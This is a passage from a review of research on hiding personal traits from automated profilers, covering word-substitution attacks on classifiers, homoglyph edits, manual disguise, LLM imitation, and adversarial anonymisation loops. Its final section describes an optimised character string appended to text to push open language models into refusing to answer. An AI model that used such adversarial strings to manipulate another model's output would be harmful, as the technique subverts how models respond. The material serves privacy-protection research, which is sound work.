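Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021), in *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, compared both kinds of edit on the same texts. Their profilers counted words and characters, as most did at the time. They wanted to help writers who know neither the real profiler nor its training data. They chose gender as the trait because gender-labelled Twitter data was the easiest to get, and they expected the results to mostly carry over to other traits because profilers for different traits tend to be built alike.

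Their method needs a substitute model, a profiler that the writer trains to guess how the unknown real one will react. It works in four steps:

1. Train the substitute, here a logistic regression, on tweets by people whose gender is known.
2. Delete each word of the writer's text in turn and see how much the substitute's score for the true label drops. This drop is the word's omission score, o(D) − o(D∖i), where D is the text and D∖i is the text without word i.
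3. Propose replacements for the words with the highest omission scores.
4. Try the replacements on the substitute and keep those that lower its score for the true label. Stop when the label flips or the words run out.

For a linear profiler that adds up weighted word counts, the omission score of a word that occurs once is its weight. In the invented example, ranking by this score would put "revise" first, then "mum".

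Most of this procedure comes from TextFooler, the synonym-swapping method whose output Morris and colleagues judged inadequate. Emmery's team added two new sources of replacements. Masked BERT hides the word and has BERT fill the gap from the surrounding text, without access to the original word. Dropout BERT only blurs the word's vector, which is meant to keep the suggestions closer to the original.

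The team could also switch on two checks from TextFooler. One requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the other favours versions of the text whose embedding stays close to that of the original. For comparison, the team made simpler changes to high-scoring words, swapping two letters in the middle, inserting a space, or using leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("f00ty").

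They tested this on 200 documents, each containing up to 100 tweets by one person. Men wrote 110 of the documents, so always answering "male" would be right 55% of the time. They attacked two profilers trained on a separate collection of tweets with crowdsourced gender labels. One was another logistic regression, which used single words and pairs of words. The other, N-GrAM, also used runs of six characters and a different learning algorithm, so it differed more from the writer's substitute.

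The table gives the accuracy of these two profilers in per cent. "Other data" means the substitute learned from tweets the team collected, and "same data" means it learned from the real profiler's training tweets.

| Alteration | Logistic regression, other data | N-GrAM, other data | Logistic regression, same data | N-GrAM, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |
| Letters flipped | 88.5 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
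| Space inserted | 76.0 | 87.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Leetspeak | 77.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 86.0 |
| TextFooler synonyms, with checks | 78.0 | 91.0 | 37.5 | 70.0 |
| Masked BERT, with checks | 76.0 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 72.5 |
| Masked BERT, no checks | 12.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 |

Flipping letters, the edit most like an ordinary typo, did not protect the writer against logistic regression and barely did against N-GrAM. Knowing the real profiler's training data hardly helped, as logistic regression was still 84.0% accurate. This makes sense because better information can tell the writer which words matter most, but a typo can only remove their weight, and a document of 100 tweets has plenty of other words for the profiler to use.

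Leetspeak and inserted spaces did somewhat better, but they reduced N-GrAM's performance less than that of the purely word-based profiler. Emmery and colleagues add that such tricks are easy to undo by cleaning the text first. A writer who made every word unknown to the profiler would also produce a text odd enough for the profiler's operator to spot and reject.

Masked BERT without checks lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 88.5% to 12.0% and that of N-GrAM from 94.0% to 42.0%, both below the 55% floor. A profiler that only lost its evidence would fall to roughly that floor, so the replacements must have added evidence for the wrong gender, as the invented −0.3 weights do.

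Pushing a profiler's accuracy far below the floor has a drawback when the trait has only two labels. An operator who knew that a gender profiler was right only 12% of the time could reverse its answers and be right 88% of the time. Emmery and colleagues point out that the opposite label may also be unwelcome, for instance if it assigns someone the political views they most dislike. They would rather leave the profiler as uncertain as possible. The final probability of 40% in the invented example is close to that.

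Changed words did not always protect better than typos. Once the replacements had to pass the checks, masked BERT left N-GrAM at 89.0%, and TextFooler left it at 91.0%, about the same as flipped letters. Leetspeak did better than either. The checks may not be the only reason, because the runs with checks also used TextFooler's rule of stopping as soon as the substitute's label flips, which leaves no margin for a different profiler. Synonyms without checks were in between, at 67.0% for N-GrAM. Most of the advantage of changed words in this experiment therefore came from giving the method more freedom, including the freedom to change the meaning.

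### What a substitute model can and cannot predict

The "same data" columns show how much small word changes can mislead a profiler that the writer knows well. Masked BERT without checks left logistic regression with no correct answers and reduced N-GrAM to 8.5% correct. Even with checks, synonyms reduced logistic regression to 37.5%.

TextFooler's original results were similarly strong, and it had even better access to the classifier it attacked. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), it could query that classifier without limit and see the confidence scores. On film-review sentences, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, using an average of 166 queries for each sentence of about 20 words.

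A writer who can't query the real profiler needs changes that fool a substitute to fool the real one too, and how well this works depends heavily on the substitute's training data. Emmery's team tried two collections. They gathered one in less than a day by searching for tweets in which people state their gender, and a substitute trained on it classified 89.0% of the real profiler's test documents correctly. The other came from hate speech research and contained mostly one tweet per author, and its substitute classified only 62.0% correctly. When masked BERT without checks used this weaker substitute, N-GrAM still got 79.0% right, compared with 42.0% when it used the better one.

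The invented example shows why a poor substitute model reduces protection. The writer picked five replacements because each lowered the substitute model's score by 0.3. If each also lowers the real profiler's score by 0.3, that score falls to −0.4. If each lowers it by only 0.2, the score falls to 0.1, which still slightly favours "teenager". If the replacements have no effect on the real profiler, the score stays at 1.1, as it would with five typos. If the profiler associates the replacements with teenagers, the score rises and the writer would have done better with typos.

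A language model is even harder to mislead, because it doesn't assign each word one fixed weight. It also uses the sentences around the replacement, which neither profiler in this experiment did.

### The changes that readers missed

Emmery and colleagues altered 20 extracts of one or more tweets with TextFooler's synonyms, masked BERT and dropout BERT, all without checks. Six people used to reading tweets judged the results. Three saw the versions based on the hate-speech substitute, and the others saw those based on the team's own collection. They read the altered versions in random order and then the 20 originals, without knowing that sentences would repeat. For each text, they said whether someone had artificially changed it and, if so, named one suspicious word.

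With the team's own collection, the raters spotted 95.0% of TextFooler's versions, 61.7% of masked BERT's and 63.3% of dropout BERT's. They correctly named a changed word in 86.7% of TextFooler's versions and 43.3% of masked BERT's. Masked BERT had changed more words than TextFooler, so the number of changes did not determine how noticeable they were. According to Emmery and colleagues, TextFooler's spelling and grammar mistakes gave it away. In one extract, it changed "ready to go home already" to "loan to go houses already".

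The raters still often noticed masked BERT's changes. They correctly identified 61.7% of its versions as altered, compared with 11.2% of the originals that they wrongly suspected. These percentages are rough because the study used three raters and 20 extracts per method. A later and much larger study of readers gives a better basis for judging which changes people notice.

An edit can also go unnoticed and still change the message. One tweet in the same extract was "i need another job asap". Masked BERT turned it into "i need another guy man", and all three raters took the extract for an unaltered text. The new version reads like an ordinary tweet, but readers would no longer know that the writer wants work. TextFooler's version, "i should another labour asap", is garbled and fooled none of the raters, but a reader might still guess that it has to do with work.

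In another extract, masked BERT turned a tweet about Donald Trump criticising Kim Jong Un after a missile launch into one about a "woman congressman" and a campaign launch. It replaced the people and the event because it had masked those words and filled the gaps with words that fit the context. By the PAN competition's criteria, masked BERT's best results are strong on safety and passable on sensibleness, but fail on soundness.

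The automatic measures hardly reflected this. For the texts altered with the help of the team's own collection, masked BERT scored only slightly below TextFooler on BERTScore and on METEOR, an older measure that counts matching words. Changing one word in a long document of tweets barely moves such a score, even if it reverses the writer's meaning.

### Why the authors still want few changes

Emmery and colleagues recommend changing only as many words as the protection requires, although these results might suggest changing more. They argue that no automatic measure could guarantee that a replacement preserved the meaning, so every additional change risks damage that the software won't catch. They suggest showing the writer several candidates for each word, with their effect on the substitute model, and letting the writer choose.

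They also suggest avoiding the problem by generating one short tweet designed to mislead the profiler and adding it to the writer's history. The tweet might seem out of place, but hardly anyone would notice it among thousands of others. Nobody had shown that such tweets would also mislead an unknown profiler, and Emmery and colleagues left that to future work.

The advice is sound for long histories, where a few edits are a tiny share of the text. It fits less well with their own experiment, in which N-GrAM was right 30 percentage points more often than logistic regression after the same masked BERT changes. How many edits are enough depends on how similar the two profilers are, which the writer doesn't know. The advice is also harder to apply to a single short post, where five changed words may be half the text.

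### Swaps that look identical on screen

A few edits seem to escape the trade-off because readers cannot see them. Computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on screen. For example, the Latin letter "a" has a Cyrillic look-alike, and such matching characters are called homoglyphs. Zero-width characters take up no space and are invisible. Software that compares stored characters treats a word altered with either as a different word.

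For a profiler that counts whole words, this works like a typo. It can remove the word's weight, but it adds no weight for the other side. Unlike with typos, a writer could do this to every word without annoying any reader, which would leave the text with no words in the profiler's vocabulary. The text would then be as anomalous to software as one written entirely in leetspeak.

There is little evidence that these swaps protect anyone. Dilworth (2025), in *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution*, proposed combining zero-width characters with translation and paraphrase, and tried some of the combinations on one short text by the programmer Eric Hughes. The test used Burrows' Delta, which measures how far a text's rates of common words are from an author's usual rates. A low value suggests the same author, so a successful alteration should raise it. The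 unaltered text scored 2.78 against Hughes's known writing, but the score fell to 2.36 with zero-width characters alone and to 2.58 with paraphrase alone.

By this measure, every alteration made the text look more like Hughes's work. Dilworth picked paraphrase as the best combination because it scored highest among the altered texts, but it still did worse than leaving the text alone. Dilworth acknowledges that the comparison material, which included Charles Dickens and Lewis Carroll, was a poor match for a technical abstract. A single text also can't settle the question.

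In a follow-up, Dilworth (2026), *Hijacking Text Heritage*, used look-alike letters to alter a growing share of the words in one sentence and ran an authorship-verification program on each version. Altering 12.5% or 25% of the words did not mislead the program, altering about 37.5% did, and going beyond 50% added little. The sentence has eight words, so these percentages correspond to one, two, three and four altered words. Dilworth's estimate that a 101-word text would need about 38 altered words assumes that the result from a single sentence scales up, which nothing in the test supports. The program compared authors and did not infer their traits. Neither study tested a language model as the profiler.

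Software can easily detect some edits that people can't see. In Dilworth (2025), *Tuning for TraceTarnish*, a classifier trained to distinguish Reddit comments from versions altered by translation, paraphrase and zero-width characters labelled every one correctly. The experiment started from only 100 comments, and the paper gives no further details of the classifier's performance. The strongest sign of alteration was a drop in the variety of words. In the first pair of texts, the ratio of different words to all words fell from 0.94 to 0.42. Zero-width characters probably contributed, since they make software split one word into several fragments, but the same texts were also translated and paraphrased, so the effect of each change can't be isolated.

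Look-alikes are also easier to reverse than ordinary misspellings. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of character edit on classifiers of online comments. On one set of comments, a look-alike method succeeded 56% of the time, but only 4% after a simple program had turned accented letters and look-alikes back into plain ones. A method that imitates human typos succeeded 76% of the time before the program was applied and 78% after. Typos survive this cleaning because they consist of ordinary letters, which is also why readers can see them.

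## Which rewrites remove the clue, and which only rephrase it?

Small edits tend to leave most of a profiler's evidence in place, but a large rewrite can too. "Mum says no match on Saturday until I've studied" keeps little of the wording of the invented post about revision, but it still describes a parent supervising schoolwork, so most readers would guess that a teenager wrote it.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang and colleagues measured how often people's rewrites fail in this way. In June and July 2025 they recruited 240 adults in the United States and showed each four short SynthPAI comments from a pool of 32. A language model could infer one trait of the fictional writer from each comment. Participants first guessed which traits a model could infer. The researchers then revealed the trait and asked for a rewrite that would hide it and keep the meaning.

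They gave the same task to ChatGPT, using a short prompt that they did not refine. They also ran the comments through Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in a message and replaces it with either a placeholder such as NAME1 or a more general term. They counted a rewrite as successful if a language model, following the procedure from the original SynthPAI tests, could no longer infer the trait.

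Participants succeeded in 28% of cases and ChatGPT in 50%. Rescriber found personal information in only 78% of comments. Of those 25 comments, it succeeded on six (24%) with placeholders and three (12%) with general terms. If the comments it left alone count as failures, its rates fall to about 19% and 9%. Rescriber is designed to remove explicit identifiers such as names, so its low score on inference is unsurprising.

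The participants did badly even though they knew which trait to hide. Most were also poor at noticing leaks beforehand. When a comment revealed the writer's location, 67% of them recognised this, but only 21% did when it revealed the writer's occupation. Random guessing would have given 40%.

### Finding the words that matter

Two participants made small edits to hide the writer's education in the comment "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" One replaced "MBA" with "Getting my degree", which worked because the model could no longer tell which degree it was. The other deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which didn't work because "MBA" still gave the degree away.

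In another comment, a taxi driver wrote that since turning 30 "folks respected me driving them around more". A participant changed this to "people just seemed to take me more seriously when I gave them rides". This replaced nearly every word but kept the reference to driving people, and the model still inferred the occupation. ChatGPT kept more of the wording but replaced the driving with "when interacting with them", which hid the occupation. Both rewrites gave the writer's age, because the task was to hide only the occupation.

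ChatGPT did worse on a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. It replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the "ornate halls", and few palaces fit that description. A participant instead wrote "local ghost story spot", changed the monarch to a man and dropped "ornate". These changes hid the city but removed most of what made the story interesting.

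General terms can also leave a less obvious clue. In a comment about photography, Rescriber hid that the writer was married when it replaced "my wife" with a placeholder, but not when it used the general term "a family member". The model inferred that someone who mentions family is probably at an age when people have families, and so is probably married.

### Which strategies worked

Wang and colleagues then sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Two researchers coded each one independently, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. A rewrite could have more than one code. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

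| Strategy | What the participant did | Rewrites using it | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Changed words or sentence structure but kept the core facts | 74 (60%) | 27 (37%) |
| Deletion | Removed words that seemed to give the trait away | 41 (33%) | 26 (63%) |
| Generalisation | Replaced something specific with a broader term | 24 (19%) | 16 (67%) |
| Added ambiguity | Made the statement vague or open to several readings | 14 (11%) | 10 (71%) |
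| Misdirection | Added false or irrelevant information | 12 (10%) | 7 (58%) |

These success rates can be compared with each other but not with the overall 28%, because the researchers tried to pick two successful and two unsuccessful rewrites for each comment. Successes are therefore far more common in this sample than among all the rewrites, where every strategy would probably have a lower rate. Only paraphrase clearly did worse than the other strategies. The differences between the last four are too small to rank them, since one or two more failures would put added ambiguity level with deletion.

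The table doesn't show that choosing a better strategy would have helped, because people who had spotted the clue could delete or generalise it, while people who hadn't could only reword the sentence. Deletion failed when people removed the wrong words. "Homegrown shop life suits me better" still revealed a shop owner without "homegrown", but not without "homegrown shop life". Some paraphrases worked because they happened to replace the clue, as when a participant turned "shakshuka" into "the tomato and egg dish my mother taught me" and hid that the writer came from Jerusalem. Wang and colleagues conclude that a privacy tool must first find the clue, as more recent automatic anonymisers do.

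Successful rewrites were less similar to the originals than unsuccessful ones, whether people, ChatGPT or Rescriber wrote them. Even so, the successful rewrites usually had BERTScores above 0.9, and none scored below 0.8. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a writer can often remove the risk with little loss of meaning.

The scores are weak evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one comment, a 23-year-old complained that every hidden spot downtown turned out to be on Instagram. A participant reduced this to "People on social media know a lot of places", which hid the writer's age. That rewrite must have scored above 0.8, although the complaint is gone. The high scores mostly show that nobody submitted unrelated text.

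These findings all concern single comments by fictional people. Participants had no stake in what the comments revealed and knew nothing about the writers' lives beyond the text. Someone editing their own post would know which details are unusual, but might be less willing to give them up.

### When paraphrase works

Paraphrase was the weakest strategy in this survey, but it hid English learners' native languages better than any other edit that Uluslu and colleagues tried. The two studies differ in who did the paraphrasing and in the type of clue. With names and places masked, Uluslu's profiler depended mostly on how the learners phrased things. In the SynthPAI comments, the writer's trait could usually be inferred from a fact, and a paraphrase keeps the facts.

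Removing a content clue takes a small, targeted edit, but hiding style clues takes broad changes because they are spread over nearly every sentence. Language-model profilers can use both kinds of clue. For example, the prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has the model consider all the information in a text "as well as language used".

Most research on hiding style deals with authorship attribution, and some of it seems to show that small changes can be enough. In the 2023 survey of defences, Wang describes a test on the *Federalist Papers*, eighteenth-century political essays, some of disputed authorship. Changing 14 words per thousand reversed a standard method's attribution. But the experimenters altered the word counts directly, without editing any sentences, so it is unclear whether a writer could make the same changes and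 keep the text readable.

In the simulation with 17 employees, Wang also translated the anonymous review into German and back. This changed only a handful of words, but the true author dropped from first place to third. The classifier looked only at function words, so it had little other evidence. Third place out of 17 would still leave the author on most shortlists.

### Disguising a style by hand

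People can also change their style deliberately. In an early experiment, Brennan and Greenstadt, in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, collected about 5,000 words of formal writing from each of 15 people with no special knowledge of linguistics. Each person then wrote two passages. In the first, they described their neighbourhood to a friend in 500 words while trying to hide their style. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then narrated their day in his style.

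Brennan and Greenstadt tested three attribution methods on groups of two to five candidate authors. On ordinary writing, a method that compared word lengths, letters and punctuation was right 95% of the time, a neural network that used features such as sentence length and readability was right 78.5% of the time, and a method based on writers' choice of synonyms was right about 92% of the time. On the disguised passages, the methods did about as well as random guessing. On the McCarthy imitations, they identified the true author less than 5% of the time on average and attributed 68% to 91% of the passages to McCarthy, depending on the method.

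Many participants said they had "dumbed down" their writing by using shorter sentences and fewer descriptive words. These changes affect every sentence and alter most of what these three methods measured. Imitation hid people even better than plain disguise. Brennan and Greenstadt suggest this may have been because it gave them a clearer idea of what to do.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of disguise. The participants' known writing consisted of essays and reports, so a chatty description of a neighbourhood would have been harder to attribute even without any attempt at disguise. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated a later version of the study. They confirmed that disguise makes texts harder to attribute, but concluded that that version had likely overstated the effect because it had no control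 group writing the same kind of passage without disguise. They also found machine translation promising, though less effective than disguise by hand.

The participants also composed new passages, so they did not have to preserve an existing message. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) doubted that ordinary users could rely on manual disguise, because it is slow and requires a good grasp of linguistic subtleties. Brennan and Greenstadt's participants needed no such expertise, but they spent 30 to 40 minutes on the task. Someone who posts several times a day would have to make that effort continually.

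### Having a language model imitate someone else

People can pass for McCarthy with effort, but two studies from 2026 suggest that simply prompting a language model rarely makes a text pass for someone else's. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of a target author's writing and asked it to rewrite a text by somebody else in that author's style. The texts were emails, text messages and tweets. Their four prompting methods ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drew up three plans, chose one by repeated votes, wrote five drafts and voted again.

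Six authorship-verification methods then judged whether the target had written the result. Zeng and Nini converted each verdict to a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [ P(evidence | same author) / P(evidence | different authors) ]

Nearly all the values were negative, which supports different authors rather than the same one, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. One method, AdHominem, often gave values near zero, which are inconclusive.

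Two of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this to people repeating themselves. In all three types of text, the model used a more varied vocabulary than the target authors did.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one of these reviewers and asked it to write a new one about a different type of product. Software turned the texts into vectors that represent style, and an imitation passed if its vector was close enough to those of the real author's reviews. The cut-off was the distance that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

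Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, largely by copying, while Claude passed 2.5% of the time, Grok 1.5% and the others never. Gemini's reviews contained about 700 sentences that matched the samples exactly, even when it was told not to copy, while the reviewers' own texts shared only 58. Gemini also copied with small changes, such as turning a reviewer's remark that "convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into one about "the developers".

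These results are less relevant to a writer avoiding a profile than they seem, because both studies tested whether a text could pass as the work of a particular person, not whether its original author remained recognisable. Hiding one's own style is probably easier. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic methods, using open models, had best success rates of 92% for hiding an author and 78% for impersonating one.

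Posing as someone from a different age group should also be easier than posing as a specific person, because many ways of writing would fit. These studies didn't test this comparison, and newer models may imitate better.

### What ordinary polishing does to a profile

Many people change their style without meaning to hide anything when they ask a language model to tidy up a draft. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts by people whose traits they knew, using neutral requests such as rephrasing or correcting the grammar. They then trained classifiers on the original texts and tested the classifiers on both versions.

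The table shows the classifiers' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the classifier's lead over random guessing that polishing removed.

| Trait | Original | Polished | Random guessing | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
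| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Polishing almost eliminated the age classifier's lead, but that classifier was already weak. Classifiers for the other traits kept more than half of their lead. In separate tests on stories and research abstracts, the polished texts stayed very close to the originals in meaning, with 87% of embedding similarities above 0.95.

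Sourati and colleagues also looked at which habits survived polishing. In the original texts, women used more words about social relationships and more negative emotion words than men did. After polishing, the difference in social words remained, but the difference in negative emotion words had largely disappeared. Words about religion and family, which were associated with certain moral values, also survived. The surviving words are mostly about a text's subject, which polishing has little need to change.

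The classifiers also tended to label people whose texts had been polished as older, male or Democratic too often, so the effect of polishing depends on who the writer is. A shift towards "older" would help a sixteen-year-old hide their age, but it would make the classifier more likely to guess a sixty-year-old's age correctly.

The polishing models are old, and the profilers were classifiers that could not reason about a text's content. A language model could still work out a writer's age from a polished sentence about the first iPhone. For the same reason, polishing would do little to hide the writer's age in the invented post. It might produce "My mum is making me revise before football on Saturday", which loses the "Ugh" and the "footy" but keeps the parent and the schoolwork. "Ugh, I've got stuff to finish before footy on Saturday" sounds more like the writer and reveals much less about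 their age. Content clues matter most in a post this short, but over hundreds of posts, the habits that polishing changes give a profiler much more evidence.

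## How do automatic rewriters trade protection against meaning?

Polishing protects a writer only by accident, because the polishing model has no information about which words reveal the writer's traits. Adversarial anonymisation, a method by Staab and colleagues, gets this information by profiling the text first. One language model guesses the writer's traits and explains its reasoning. Another rewrites the text so that the reasoning no longer supports the guess, and the process repeats on the new version.

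### The loop, step by step

If tᵢ is the text after i rewrites, each round has two steps:

Aᵢ = M_inf(tᵢ)

tᵢ₊₁ = M_anon(tᵢ, Aᵢ)

M_inf is the profiling model and M_anon is the rewriting model. Aᵢ contains the guesses for each trait the writer wants to hide, with the reasoning behind them and a certainty score from 1 (a guess based only on stereotypes) to 5 (clear evidence in the text). The loop ends when the profiling model can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds. Both models see only the current version, so the profiling model has no more information than an outsider would.

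The rewriting model is instructed to change only the relevant parts of the text. It may make a detail more general but not invent a new one. For example, "my husband and I" may become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I".

On the invented post about revision, the loop might run as follows. The rewrites, guesses and certainties are also invented.

| Rewrites | Text | What a profiler could infer | Certainty about age | Original words changed |
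|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ugh, my mum's making me revise before footy on Saturday | A British schoolchild | 5 | – |
| 1 | Ugh, my family's making me study before football on Saturday | A teenager living at home, country unclear | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | Ugh, I have to study before football on Saturday | A student, perhaps 16 to 24 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | Ugh, I have things to do before the game on Saturday | Little about age | 1 | 6 of 10 |

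The first rewrite removes the British vocabulary and loses almost no meaning. The second drops the parent, who was half of the complaint. The third drops the studying, but the share of original words changed stays at 6 of 10 because "study" and "football" had already replaced original words. A count of changed words would therefore miss this last loss of meaning.

In a worked example by Staab and colleagues, a 45-year-old jokes about high school in Texas, mentioning teased bangs, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads and a resemblance to Madonna. GPT-4 first guessed that the writer was 43. Its guess was 38 after one rewrite, 42 after two and 28 after three, so another round does not always help. By a word-by-word count, the three rewrites removed or replaced 20 of the 85 words, but those words contained most of the joke. The final version refers only to "certain fashion choices" and a "pop culture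 figure".

In another example, a beer drinker in Cape Town wrote a comment that used the word "yebo", Zulu for "yes", and mentioned the coast. A single rewrite changed 18 of the 121 words and moved GPT-4's first guess from South Africa to the United States. The comment still praised the same kind of beer and joked about pupils bribing their head teacher.

### Thirteen models against a commercial tool

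Staab and colleagues tested the method with 13 language models on 426 real Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words. GPT-4 then profiled all the results. For comparison, they had Microsoft's Azure Language Service find names, places, dates and similar items and replace them with asterisks.

GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original texts and 66.3% after Azure processed them. When GPT-4 filled both roles in the loop, it inferred 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The first three rounds lowered its accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the next two by fewer than four.

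The researchers measured what the texts lost by averaging three scores: GPT-4's ratings of readability and preserved meaning, and word overlap with the original. Azure scored 0.76 out of 1, and all the models they tried in the loop did better than Azure on both this average and protection. Azure did better on word overlap alone because it altered less of the text, but its texts were harder to read.

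When GPT-4 rewrote the texts without the profiler's explanations, five rounds protected less than two rounds with them. DIPPER, a model built only to paraphrase, hardly lowered the profiler's accuracy but greatly reduced the texts' utility. People's own paraphrases also often failed to hide a trait.

More capable models gave better trade-offs between protection and meaning. Among five sizes of Qwen, each larger model did better than the smaller ones. However, GPT-4 scored lower on utility after one round than the less capable Yi-34B, because it detected more clues about the author and so changed more of the text. A light first edit can mean that the model missed clues.

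The rewrites lost more meaning with each round. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median embedding similarity to the original comment was 0.93 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.84 after three. Random pairs of comments scored 0.23, so even the third-round rewrites stayed close to the original by this measure.

In a side test on medical exam questions, the researchers measured meaning more directly by checking whether GPT-4o could still answer the questions. It answered 85.4% of the originals correctly, 81.4% after one round and 77.6% after two. After Azure's edits it answered 81.5% correctly, about the same as after one round. Azure also protected almost as much, since the profiler inferred 64.1% of the traits, compared with 63.1% after one round. The questions typically state a patient's age and sex outright, so a tool that looks for explicit details can find them, whereas the loop's advantage is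 largest when the clues are indirect.

### What the profiler can still infer

GPT-4's accuracy was still 41.6% after five rounds, but more than 80% of its remaining guesses had a certainty of 1 or 2. It was both correct and at least moderately certain (3 or higher) for only 7.7% of the traits. Some correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a post about lipstick shades may contain no other sign of the writer's sex, but a profiler that guesses "female" will usually be right.

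Whether those guesses count as a failure depends on how the profiler's operator uses them. An investigator who needs evidence could do little with a guess of certainty 1, but a company sorting thousands of people into marketing groups might use it anyway, in which case the writer would be no better off than before.

Staab and colleagues also examined the cases in which GPT-4 was still confidently correct after three rounds. All but one concerned sex, relationship status or education, and in these the trait was closely tied to the message. The writers described giving birth, dating through apps or struggling with college courses. A rewrite of a post about student life, for example, cannot hide that subject without changing what the post is about.

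Cities were easier to hide than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure, but it still named the right country in 46.1%.

These results may slightly overstate the method's protection, because GPT-4 was both the model in the loop and the final profiler. The researchers checked this by also using Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B as profilers. The three largely agreed for four rounds, but after the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated its own protection by about four points. All three models are now old. A current profiler would probably find more in the same rewrites, though a current rewriting model would probably also leave fewer clues.

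### The preference study

Fifty native English speakers rated versions of 100 synthetic comments, half of them altered by Azure and half by GPT-4 in the loop. The GPT-4 versions came in equal numbers from the first three rounds. Participants first rated how readable the altered text was and whether it looked like a typical online post. They then saw the original, rated how well the altered text kept its meaning, and judged whether it would be an acceptable replacement for someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

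Five people rated each version. The researchers took the median rating, scaled it to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged it over the texts.

| Rating | Azure | Loop, one round | Loop, two rounds | Loop, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Typical online post | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Acceptable replacement | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

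The loop's texts stayed readable throughout, but their meaning ratings fell with every round. Readability and meaning can diverge because a vague sentence is often easy to read.

The medians in the last two rows overstate agreement. Those questions had yes-or-no answers, so three yes votes out of five give the same median as five. The loop's means are 0.85 for typical and 0.80 for acceptable, still far above Azure's 0.47 and 0.43.

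No participant rated two versions of the same text, so the "preference" is a difference between separate ratings. Azure was also easy to outscore, because its strings of asterisks make any comment look odd. The participants had not written the comments themselves. A rater might not mind "brutal" Stockholm winters becoming a "noticeable" cold season, but the person who lived through them might object.

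### Rewriting the clue or stopping the answer

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* builds on this loop and adds a second way to succeed. A profiler that refuses to answer also fails to profile the writer. The paper therefore sets out to minimise the average, over writers and their texts, of

Σⱼ [ 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) − λ · 1(ŷⱼ = refusal) ]

Here yⱼ is the writer's true value for trait j and ŷⱼ is the profiler's answer. 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A correct guess adds 1, a wrong guess adds 0, and a refusal subtracts λ, a positive weight. The larger λ is, the more a refusal is worth compared with a wrong guess.

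This weight can hide a leak. With λ = 1, a text scores 1 − 1 = 0 if the profiler gets one trait right and refuses to guess another. A text for which it gets both wrong also scores 0, but most writers would much prefer that result. There is still a reason to reward refusals, since a profiler that has to guess a trait with only two possible values will often be right.

The method has two parts, and neither optimises this sum directly. The first, TRACE, is a more targeted version of the loop. It gives the rewriting model a list of the words that received the most attention from a small Llama model when prompted to infer the trait, and a step-by-step account of how the profiler reached its guess, with quotations from the text. With GPT-3.5 as rewriter and profiler, accuracy fell from 37.1% with the plain loop to about 31.5% with either addition and 26.9% with both.

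The second part, RPS, appends a string of characters to the text without changing the writer's words. A program makes random changes to the string and keeps those that make a particular language model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. Tuning the string requires access to the model's word probabilities, so the researchers could do it only on open models.

The table shows the percentage of traits inferred correctly from SynthPAI, the collection of comments by fictional people. GPT-4o rewrote the comments for both the plain loop and TRACE.

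| Profiler | Unaltered | Plain loop | TRACE | Appended string alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 41.9 | 33.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 | 43.9 | 34.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 35.3 | 30.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 41.5 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 5.6 |

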